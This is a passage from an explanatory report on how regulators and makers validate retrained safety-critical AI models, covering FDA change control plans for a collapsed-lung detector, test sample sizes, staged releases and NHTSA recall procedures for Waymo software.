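- The method for developing, validating and introducing them: each new version must find at least 95 per cent of collapsed lungs on every type of machine, old and new, in tests on fresh images.
- An assessment of their impact: retraining may cause more false alarms in children, so the maker will test for these separately.

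The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then introduce the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that the maker has to implement these changes exactly as planned. If a new version finds only 94 per cent of collapsed lungs on one type of machine, the maker cannot release it under this plan.

The FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in December 2024 and the current version in August 2025. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who looked at devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most manufacturers did not use PCCPs. They call this a "missed opportunity" to improve the devices.

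A plan's tests have to check more than the average, because a better average alone would have allowed the retrained pedestrian detector that misses 22 per cent of wheelchair users. The impact assessment also has to cover every function that uses the model's output, or it could overlook an interaction like the one in Waymo's software.

### Whether updating outruns assessment

A developer who retrains often may never finish testing any version. For example, the 15,000-approach test of the aircraft braking component takes ten aircraft about six months. If the team retrains every month, each version completes only 2,500 approaches. Even with no misses, that many approaches can show only that the miss rate is below about 12 in 10,000, six times the limit.

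The simplest answer is to retrain less often, and only when an indicator shows a need, but known faults then stay in service longer. Replaying recordings is faster. The team can run a new version of the sign detector on all 15,000 stored approaches within days, although each release also needs some fresh recordings. Like shadow mode, replay is much less useful for a model that steers.

A staged release puts the new version in a few vehicles first and stops if an alarm goes off. This limits how many people a fault can affect, but rare faults take time to appear. If a fault occurs in one in 1,000 bus encounters, the vehicles need about 3,000 encounters for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The team should therefore set the length of each stage in encounters instead of days.

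Regulators could also accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The FDA is considering this for medical devices that use generative AI, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The agency published the idea on 18 August in a discussion paper that does not commit it to anything (FDA, 2026). This exchange is reasonable if errors do little harm and are noticed quickly, but not for a pedestrian detector, whose errors can kill and may go unnoticed for weeks. The FDA's proposed risk framework, which ranks devices by their autonomy and the consequences of a wrong output, could help distinguish such cases.

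Waymo favours further discussion of recall procedures for self-driving software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). Requiring recall reports to include test results and encounter counts would be useful. Under such a rule, NHTSA could have examined the evidence for the school-bus fix in December 2025, eleven months before it opened its inquiry into whether the fix had worked.
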